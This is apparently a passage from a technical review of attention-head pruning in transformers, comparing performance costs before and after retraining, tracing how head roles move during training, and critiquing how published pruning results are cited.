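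When random removal did not have to match the head counts of the learned choice, the learned choice had no advantage with 75 or 58 heads left. With 36 and 26 left, it lost 0.33 and 0.42 BLEU less than random removal. Random removal may look slightly better than it is, because a weaker full model leaves more room for 30 epochs of fine-tuning to help. The choice of heads seems to matter little until about three quarters of them are gone.

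Even that advantage may come from removing heads gradually rather than from choosing better ones to remove. The gates shut during training, so the other weights could adjust as heads disappeared, whereas Budhraja and colleagues removed heads in a single step and then fine-tuned. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could remove the heads that the gates shut off from the original model in one step, fine-tune it, and compare it with fine-tuned models that lost the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer.

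Other comparisons give mixed support for learning which heads to keep. For English to German, *Plug-in, Trainable Gate for Streamlining Arbitrary Neural Networks* (2019) kept 38% of the heads using another kind of learned gate and lost 0.18 BLEU. Budhraja and colleagues kept a random 40% and lost 0.07 BLEU, though they started from a different full model. On BERT, Zhang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing heads in an already fine-tuned model, one using a penalty on the number of heads and the other using importance scores. Both did worse overall than random removal before fine-tuning, but the method using importance scores mostly beat random removal once it included retraining. The amount and timing of training may therefore explain more of these differences than the choice of heads.

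The models trained from scratch scored lower than the pruned ones at every size, by 0.15 BLEU at 75 heads (29.47 against 29.62) and by 0.49 at 26 (28.41 against 28.90). On subtitles the gap grew from 0.01 at 104 heads to 0.43 at 28. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles when a model has few of them from the start. That is possible, but their only evidence is BLEU scores, not a count of roles in the scratch models. The pruned models also had more training in total, since they started from a trained model.

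*Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) gives some support to the idea that extra heads help mainly at the start of training. Removing heads before training lowered translation quality, but removing up to three quarters of them early in training lowered BLEU by only 0.1 on average from Turkish to English. If a head is useful only while the network is learning, removing it from the finished network could be harmless even though training without it would have gone worse.

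### Functions that move to other places

The clearest case of a function returning in a new place after pruning involves neurons rather than attention heads. Lo and colleagues pruned half the neurons in a DistilBERT model, which relearned to recognise names when retrained, and looked at which words individual neurons responded to. One neuron in layer 5 originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top five words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". The neuron had taken on words related to places and kept part of its old role.

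The evidence that the function moved to earlier layers is weaker. Before pruning, 22% of the neurons that responded most to place names were in layer 6 and 14% were in layer 4. Afterwards, 9% were in layer 6 and 20% in layer 4. But the measure ranks neurons against each other, so some will always be at the top, even if none has relearned anything. Removing the original top half, which was concentrated in the late layers, could shift the ranking towards earlier layers.

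A control on a second model, DistilGPT2, shows that a neuron's strong response is a poor guide to its importance. Removing the half of the neurons that responded most to place names lowered F1 by only 0.049, while removing a random half lowered it by 0.224. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably don't represent coherent concepts that the task needs. But in that case, removing random neurons should have lowered F1 less than removing the responsive ones.

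Roles can also move between heads during ordinary training, with nothing removed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed how language models learn to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". Pythia-1B did this with 99.0% accuracy after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and with 94.8% accuracy at the end. At first, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end. None of ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

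The neurons involved were much more stable than the heads. At step 18,000, Yao and colleagues needed 21 neurons at the subject's position to account for at least half of the behaviour in Pythia-1B, and 18 of these were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. As the main head changed, many of the neurons involved in agreement began to write to or read from the new main head. A head can therefore lose its role even though the components that supply its information remain.

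*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes heads exchanging roles during the training of a model with 160 million parameters. One head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another, which predicted the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took it up. The model's overall method for completing sentences with the right name stayed the same, so a description of a model's method can remain correct after different heads have taken over its steps.

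Some role changes tend to go in one direction. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that many of the heads that end up representing the task shown by a prompt's examples behave like induction heads first. It found no changes in the opposite direction. According to *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), heads often switch between inactive and specialised roles in both directions, while general-purpose heads are more stable. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) suggests that useful heads may move to later layers during fine-tuning. Its evidence is a difference in attention scores summed over each layer, which could also arise if heads already in the later layers became stronger.

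However, heads don't always change roles. In a model with only 14 million parameters, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads kept copying throughout training, even when the experimenters changed the training data to strengthen or weaken them. The changes in larger models also took place over billions of tokens of pretraining, and a short fine-tuning run may change much less. But after most heads are removed, training pushes the remaining ones to change in a way that ordinary training doesn't. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a particular surviving head kept its role.

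### Checking a head's identity

Checking whether surviving heads still do the same thing requires three saved networks: the original, the pruned network before retraining, and the pruned network after retraining. The experimenter runs all three on the same held-out text and compares each surviving head's attention, its output, and the effect of removing it.

For attention, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, give a measure that works for any pair of networks with the same tokens. For head $h$,

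$$\Delta A_h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T_k} \sum_{i=1}^{T_k} D\!\left(A^{\text{before}}_{h,i,k} \,\|\, A^{\text{after}}_{h,i,k}\right),$$

where $A_{h,i,k}$ holds the head's attention weights from token $i$ of text $k$, $T_k$ is the number of tokens in that text, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if the head attends exactly as before.

A large value is hard to interpret without a scale. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) provides one for models that run the same layers repeatedly. It describes each head's attention with a numerical "fingerprint" and divides the distance the fingerprint moves between repetitions by the distance between different heads' fingerprints. A ratio of 0 means the head's role is fixed, and a ratio of 1 means the head changes as much between repetitions as heads differ from one another, so it has no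 distinct role. The models tested scored between 0.02 and 0.44, and about half of the movement was common to all heads.

The same ratio would work for retraining, ideally after subtracting the common movement. Comparing each survivor with the removed heads would also be useful. If a survivor's attention now resembles a removed head's attention more than its own earlier attention, it has probably taken over some of that head's role.

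Comparing a head's attention before and after retraining isn't enough to show whether it still does the same thing. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy sequences of brackets, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads clearly attended to closing brackets, although this doesn't help with copying, and the network could pass each token along the residual stream without using attention. Li and colleagues found that the layers whose attention changed most during fine-tuning were not necessarily the ones that mattered most for the task. A head's values and output projection can also change while its attention stays the same, so the experimenter needs to compare the vectors $W_O^h r^h$ that the head adds to the residual stream as well.

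Unchanged weights don't show that a head still does what it did either, because its behaviour also depends on its input. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's neurons and left intact the 26 heads known to help complete sentences with the right name. Those heads received different inputs after pruning, because the internal vectors in an early layer changed so much that a tool trained to reconstruct them made errors over 350 times as large as before.

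The third comparison is the effect of removing the surviving head itself, on several tasks. Yao and colleagues use two measures that suit this purpose. Let $G$ be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, in log-probability. The head's necessity is the share of $G$ that disappears when its output is replaced by its average:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{mean}}}{G}.$$

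To measure a head's sufficiency, its output is replaced with its output from the matching sentence with the other subject ("key" for "keys"). Sufficiency is the resulting shift in preference towards the other verb, as a share of the shift from swapping the whole sentence. For the main head in the final Pythia-1B, the two measures were 67% and 68%. If both measures fall for a surviving head on its old task and rise on another, its role has changed.

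Removing a head can have a larger effect than before even if the head itself has not changed. In the toy network with a correlation of 0.9, head A survives the removal of head B.

| Network | Head A's output | Cost of removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $6x_1$ | 36 |
| B removed, before retraining | $6x_1$ | 79.2 |
| B removed, after retraining | $9.6x_1$ | 92.16 |

Head A reads $x_1$ in all three networks, so comparing its attention across them would show no change. The damage from removing A grows by 56.16, but 43.2 of that increase comes from removing B, before any retraining. The remaining 12.96 comes from the change in A's output. An experimenter who compared only the first network with the last would attribute the whole increase to retraining.

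The full model, given the same amount of extra training, is a useful control here too. If a head's attention and output change just as much in that model, removing the other heads probably didn't cause the change.

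## Measuring the same removal before and after retraining

An experimenter who saves the pruned network both before and after retraining, as the identity checks above require, can measure the performance drop from removing the same heads at both points. Many papers report only one of these drops. Where both are available, they sometimes rank the same sets of heads in opposite orders.

### Choosing heads by immediate or final cost

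*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* reports this kind of reversal for a change milder than removal. The researchers trained a language model with 144 heads and 124 million parameters. Halfway through pretraining, they fixed the attention weights of 36 heads, using each head's average weights over a sample of texts for every text. Unlike a removed head, which adds nothing, a fixed head still passes on information about the current text because its values depend on that text.

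They tried several scores for choosing the 36 heads. One was attention variance, which measures how much a head's attention weights differ between texts. Another, residual cosine, measures how far the residual stream turns when the experimenter fixes one head:

$$s = \text{average of } \left(1 - \cos(Y, \tilde{Y})\right)$$

Here $Y$ is a token's vector just after the layer's attention part, and $\tilde{Y}$ is the same vector with that one head fixed. Under both scores, the heads with the lowest values are pruned first.

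| | Residual cosine | Attention variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the immediate cost of fixing one head | 0.810 | 0.723 |
| Rise in perplexity just after fixing 36 heads | 4.136% | 5.092% |
| Rise after 2,500 more training updates | 0.792% | 0.665% |

Residual cosine better predicted how much removing a head would immediately hurt performance, but removing the heads selected with it gave a worse model after retraining. The last row shows the drop in performance relative to a model that kept its ordinary attention and had the same further training.

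The paper suggests that interactions between the chosen heads, adaptation during training, or both could explain the reversal. Interactions were clearly strong, because the single-head effects add up to only about 1% and 2%. But in the middle row, the residual-cosine set was still ahead with all 36 heads fixed together, so the order changed during training. The two sets share 23 heads, so the difference comes from the other 13 in each. The difference is small (0.126%, with a 95% interval from 0.102% to 0.150%), and the interval covers only uncertainty from the choice of test texts. Both sets came from a single pretraining run, so another run might not show the reversal.

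A small rise in perplexity at the end of training is weak evidence that the rise was small when the heads were fixed. When the researchers fixed a quarter of the heads three quarters of the way through training, with about 0.6 billion tokens left, final perplexity was 0.94% higher. When they fixed a quarter of the heads at the very end, it was 8.17% higher.

### Fixing a head and removing it

The same paper also removed heads, this time after 5,000 updates, and then trained for another 2,500. The table gives averages over three pretraining runs.

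| Change to 36 of the 144 heads | Final perplexity | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.56 | |
| Fix the attention of the heads with the lowest variance | 22.92 | 1.6% |
| Remove the same heads | 23.02 | 2.0% |
| Remove the heads with the lowest gradient scores | 22.87 | 1.3% |

The gradient score is a version of the one Michel and colleagues used. Removing the heads selected by this score did less harm than just fixing the attention of the low-variance heads. Low variance is therefore a good reason to fix a head's attention but a weaker reason to remove the head, a distinction the paper also draws. The gradient score was computed before any retraining, so a fixed-weight measure can sometimes be a good basis for choosing which heads to remove from a network that will train further. However, these perplexities were all measured after the extra training, so they don't indicate which removal did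 more damage at first.

For one task, the paper gives scores before and after heads were removed. The researchers trained a model to look up values by their keys in texts with eight key-value pairs, then removed 36 heads and continued training, testing the model at intervals. Accuracy with eight pairs stayed above 99% throughout. The score immediately after the removal is a clear fixed-weight result, because it shows that the model could already do the task without those heads. The results were very different with 32 pairs, which the model had not trained on.

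| Further updates | Full model | Low-variance heads removed | Low-gradient heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.1% | 60.8% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 51.9% | 51.5% | 53.7% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 56.1% | 46.5% |
| 500 | 44.7% | 56.8% | 48.1% |

Removing the low-variance heads seems to help by 14 points before retraining, make no difference after 50 updates, hurt after 200 and help again after 500. But the full model's accuracy changed by 17 points between the last two tests. An experimenter who tested only once after retraining could report a benefit or a harm, depending on when they stopped. A fair comparison on this test would need several training runs, with the full model tested at every interval.

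### Large language models before and after recovery

Most recovery training for large language models uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The layer then computes with $W + BA$, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gets 65,536 trainable parameters, about 0.4% of the number of weights in $W$.

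Kara laouar, Bouyahiaoui and Boutorh (2026), in *TriSP*, removed heads and feed-forward neurons together, then trained LoRA matrices on 25,000 instruction examples for two epochs. *GatePrune* (2025) removed attention entirely from 20 layers, then trained LoRA matrices for 2,000 steps on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Both measured perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Reported by | Model | Removed | Intact | Before training | After training |
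|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kara laouar and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | 20% of the model | 5.47 | 7.06 | 6.80 |
| Kara laouar and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 20% of the model | 5.25 | 6.15 | 6.35 |
| Kara laouar and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 50% of the model | 6.78 | 31.67 | 14.82 |
| *GatePrune* | Vicuna-7B | Attention in 20 layers | 6.78 | 321.49 | 11.96 |
| *GatePrune* | Vicuna-13B | Attention in 20 layers | 5.95 | 14.13 | 6.57 |

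Vicuna-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the fourth row is for a model with 640 of its 1,024 heads removed. That model was close to useless until it was trained further.

Whether the Mistral model recovered depends on the measure. In the Mistral row, perplexity got worse with recovery training, but the same training raised the model's average accuracy on six commonsense tests from 59.5% to 62.6%. Training on instructions probably made the model better at answering questions and slightly worse at predicting encyclopedia text.

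None of these rows includes the full model after the same extra training. *No Free Swap* (2026) shows how much that can matter, although it removed whole layers, including their feed-forward blocks. The intact model, Qwen3-8B, had a perplexity of 23.5 on WikiText-2, and 200 short LoRA steps on text from the same collection lowered it to 17.3. With one layer removed and the same training, perplexity was about 17.6, which is slightly worse than the retrained intact model but looks like a large improvement if compared with the original 23.5. Measured against the retrained intact model, which is the fairer baseline, training repaired 60% of the damage from removing one layer and 48% of the damage from removing three. *GatePrune* also trained and tested on WikiText-2, so its perplexities after training probably make the recovery look more complete than it was.

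Retraining can also hide differences between ways of choosing what to remove. *GatePrune* compared two methods on Vicuna-13B. Before retraining, perplexity was 14.13 with one and 25.88 with the other; afterward, it was 6.57 and 6.65. On LLaMA-2-13B, the method that was slightly better before retraining was slightly worse afterward. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that its own method and an older one performed about the same after removing a quarter of the blocks and retraining for ten epochs.

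Without retraining, how heads are chosen for removal can greatly affect perplexity. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) removed 128 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B and left the feed-forward blocks unchanged. Perplexity was 11.1 when they chose heads by gradients and 1,608 when they chose them by the size of weights and activations.

The score before retraining has to be able to show differences between removals, though. When Liu and Liu tested three older methods that removed a seventh of the heads in Gemma2-9B, all three took its accuracy on school mathematics from 68.3% to 0.0%. Since all three scored zero, the test can't show which removal did more damage. The zeros may also reflect a failure to give coherent answers, which Salim and colleagues suspected in their pruned models. They found that the ability to follow instructions failed first in Llama-3.1-8B.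 With 30% of the model removed, its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more gradually. Measuring the log-probability of the correct answer would help to distinguish a model that can't do the arithmetic from one that can't write out its answer, since the measure doesn't depend on the model writing anything.

Salim and colleagues also measured how removal alone changes the importance of what remains. They scored the surviving heads and feed-forward channels in the intact model and again in the pruned one. Within layers, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 when 10% of the model was removed and 0.69 to 0.77 when half was removed. Importance scores from the intact model can therefore be partly out of date before retraining starts.

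### Retraining in steps

Two measurements show how much retraining restored but not what kind of change restored it. An experimenter can learn more by letting the network change a little at a time. If each step trains everything from the step before plus something new, starts from the best weights so far and keeps the best result, the training loss can only fall or stay the same:

$$L_{\text{fixed}} \ge L_{\text{constants}} \ge L_{\text{normalisation}} \ge L_{\text{small addition}} \ge L_{\text{all weights}}$$

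The fall at each step is the contribution of the newly trainable weights. The interpretations in the table are inferences from what each kind of weight can change, not experimental findings.

| Step | What may change | What recovery at this step suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | One fixed vector for each removed head | The network missed the head's average output |
| Normalisation | Scales and shifts in the normalisation layers | The remaining signals had the wrong size or balance for later layers |
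| Small addition | A low-rank addition to the weight matrices | Surviving parts needed a limited adjustment, which may include taking over a function |
| All weights | Everything that remains | The network could learn a substitute, perhaps by a new method |

Kara laouar and colleagues measured two of these steps in Vicuna-7B with half the model removed. Adding back the average output of the removed parts lowered perplexity from 31.67 to 20.79, and LoRA alone lowered it to 14.82. Measured in loss (the logarithm of perplexity), the averages reversed about 27% of the damage and LoRA about 49%. With 30% of the model removed, the shares were 26% and 39%. So around a quarter of the apparent damage came from missing averages, which carry no information about the particular text. The LoRA runs left out the averages, so the second step does not build on the first. The removed parts also included feed-forward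 neurons, not just attention heads.

Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) tested more of the steps in *PERP*, but they removed individual weights instead of heads. They set the smallest weights in OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to zero and then retrained different parts of the model for 1,000 updates. Before pruning, the model had a perplexity of 12.47.

| Part retrained | Share of parameters | Perplexity, 50% of weights removed | Perplexity, 70% removed |
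|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 265.13 | 7,252.22 |
| Normalisation | 0.013% | 17.24 | 58.08 |
| Biases | 0.034% | 16.56 | 37.24 |
| Low-rank addition | 0.882% | 15.75 | 25.58 |
| All weights | 100% | 15.63 | 26.86 |

With 50% of the weights pruned, retraining only the normalisation weights reduced the loss by about 97% as much as full retraining did. At 70%, it reduced the loss by about 86% as much. Extra training doesn't explain this, because Zimmer and colleagues found that retraining the intact model on the same data brought no benefit. They argue that pruning distorts what the model has learned without destroying most of it, so a small realignment is enough. This explanation is convincing for the 50% result, because it would be hard for the retrained 0.013% of the parameters to store a replacement for everything that half the weights had done.

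The result may not carry over to heads, because removing half the weights throughout the network damages each head but leaves it running, while a removed head has nothing left to realign. Normalisation weights can also change where a head attends, because they rescale the vectors from which heads compute queries and keys. Zimmer and colleagues cite earlier work in which training only these weights gave otherwise random networks significant accuracy. Recovery at this step therefore needs the same control as mask training, which is to repeat the step on a network with random weights.

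To test heads directly, an experimenter could remove a model's induction heads, whose function is known, and check at which step the model begins to copy repeated text again. If copying returned with constants alone, those heads can't have been necessary for finding what to copy. If it returned only with the low-rank addition, the experimenter could look for remaining heads that had begun to attend to the right tokens.

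Neuroscientists have found a similar difference between immediate and lasting effects. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, temporarily silenced one brain area in rats and another in songbirds. The silencing badly disrupted a learned movement in the rats and song in the birds, although both skills recover on their own after permanent damage to the same areas. In the birds, silencing disrupted a second area, further along the pathway, that controls song. After permanent damage, that area's activity and the song both returned to normal within days. Removing a head could likewise do most of its immediate harm by disrupting later layers. The parallel is limited because brain tissue can regulate its own activity, while a network with fixed weights stays disrupted until someone adjusts it.

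### Reading a pair of results

The table applies only if the performance drop after retraining comes from a matched comparison and the experimenter decided beforehand what counts as a small drop. Its conclusions are limited to the removed heads as a group and to the task tested.

| Cost before retraining | Cost after retraining | Conclusion it allows | Conclusion it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The network could already do the task without these heads | Retraining was necessary to make the removal affordable |
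| Large | Small | The network depended on the heads, and the remaining weights can learn to do without them | The heads were redundant in the original network |
| Large | Large | The network depended on the heads, and this retraining did not make up for them | The heads were redundant, or easy to replace with this training |
| Small | Large | The full network gained more from extra training, or retraining harmed the pruned one | The original network needed the heads for the task |
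| Not measured | Small | The remaining weights can do the task after training | The task requires the removed heads |

A large drop in performance before retraining shows that the model depended on the removed heads, but not necessarily on a specific function they performed. The drop can also occur because later layers no longer receive the heads' average output, or because they receive signals of the wrong size. Researchers should therefore test replacing the heads' output with a constant and adjusting the normalisation before they claim that a head has a specific function. Small drops both before and after retraining don't show that the heads did nothing, because other heads may have duplicated their function or compensated for their removal.

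On MNLI, Prasanna and colleagues' "bad" subnetwork of BERT fits the second row, although it had lost feed-forward blocks as well as heads.

### Checking published claims

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites Michel and colleagues and Voita and colleagues together for the claim that models have "a majority of heads removable without catastrophic performance loss". The claim is defensible because "catastrophic" is a loose term, but it combines a result with fixed weights and a result with retraining. It would be more accurate to say that BERT could lose about half its heads on some tasks without retraining, and that a translation encoder could lose about four fifths of its heads while the rest of the encoder adapted.

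Voita and colleagues concluded that pruning removed specialised heads last, including positional heads, which attend to neighbouring tokens. Another sentence in the same survey reverses this, crediting them with finding that positional heads were among the least important "by ablation metrics". Their evidence also did not come from ablation with fixed weights.

Dewage and colleagues write that heads whose weights have near-average norms are "mostly redundant and can be safely removed". They did not retrain, so this is a claim about the original network. It holds for some tasks but not in general. A version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, kept at least 92.8% accuracy on film reviews after losing a quarter of its heads. But when they used their score to remove a quarter of the heads in Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 41.4, compared with 17.7 when they chose heads by gradients. When they removed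 half the heads, raising the threshold for an unusually large norm from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations lowered perplexity from 7,227 to 283. If the heads below the threshold were mostly redundant, such a small change should have made little difference.

*GatePrune* concludes that "even aggressive pruning can be stabilised by brief low-rank fine-tuning", a claim that fits its evidence better. The claim is about what training can repair, and the paper gives scores from before and after training. "Stabilised" also doesn't overstate the result for Vicuna-7B, whose perplexity after training was still 76% above its original value. It would be wrong to cite the conclusion as evidence that the attention in those 20 layers had been unnecessary.
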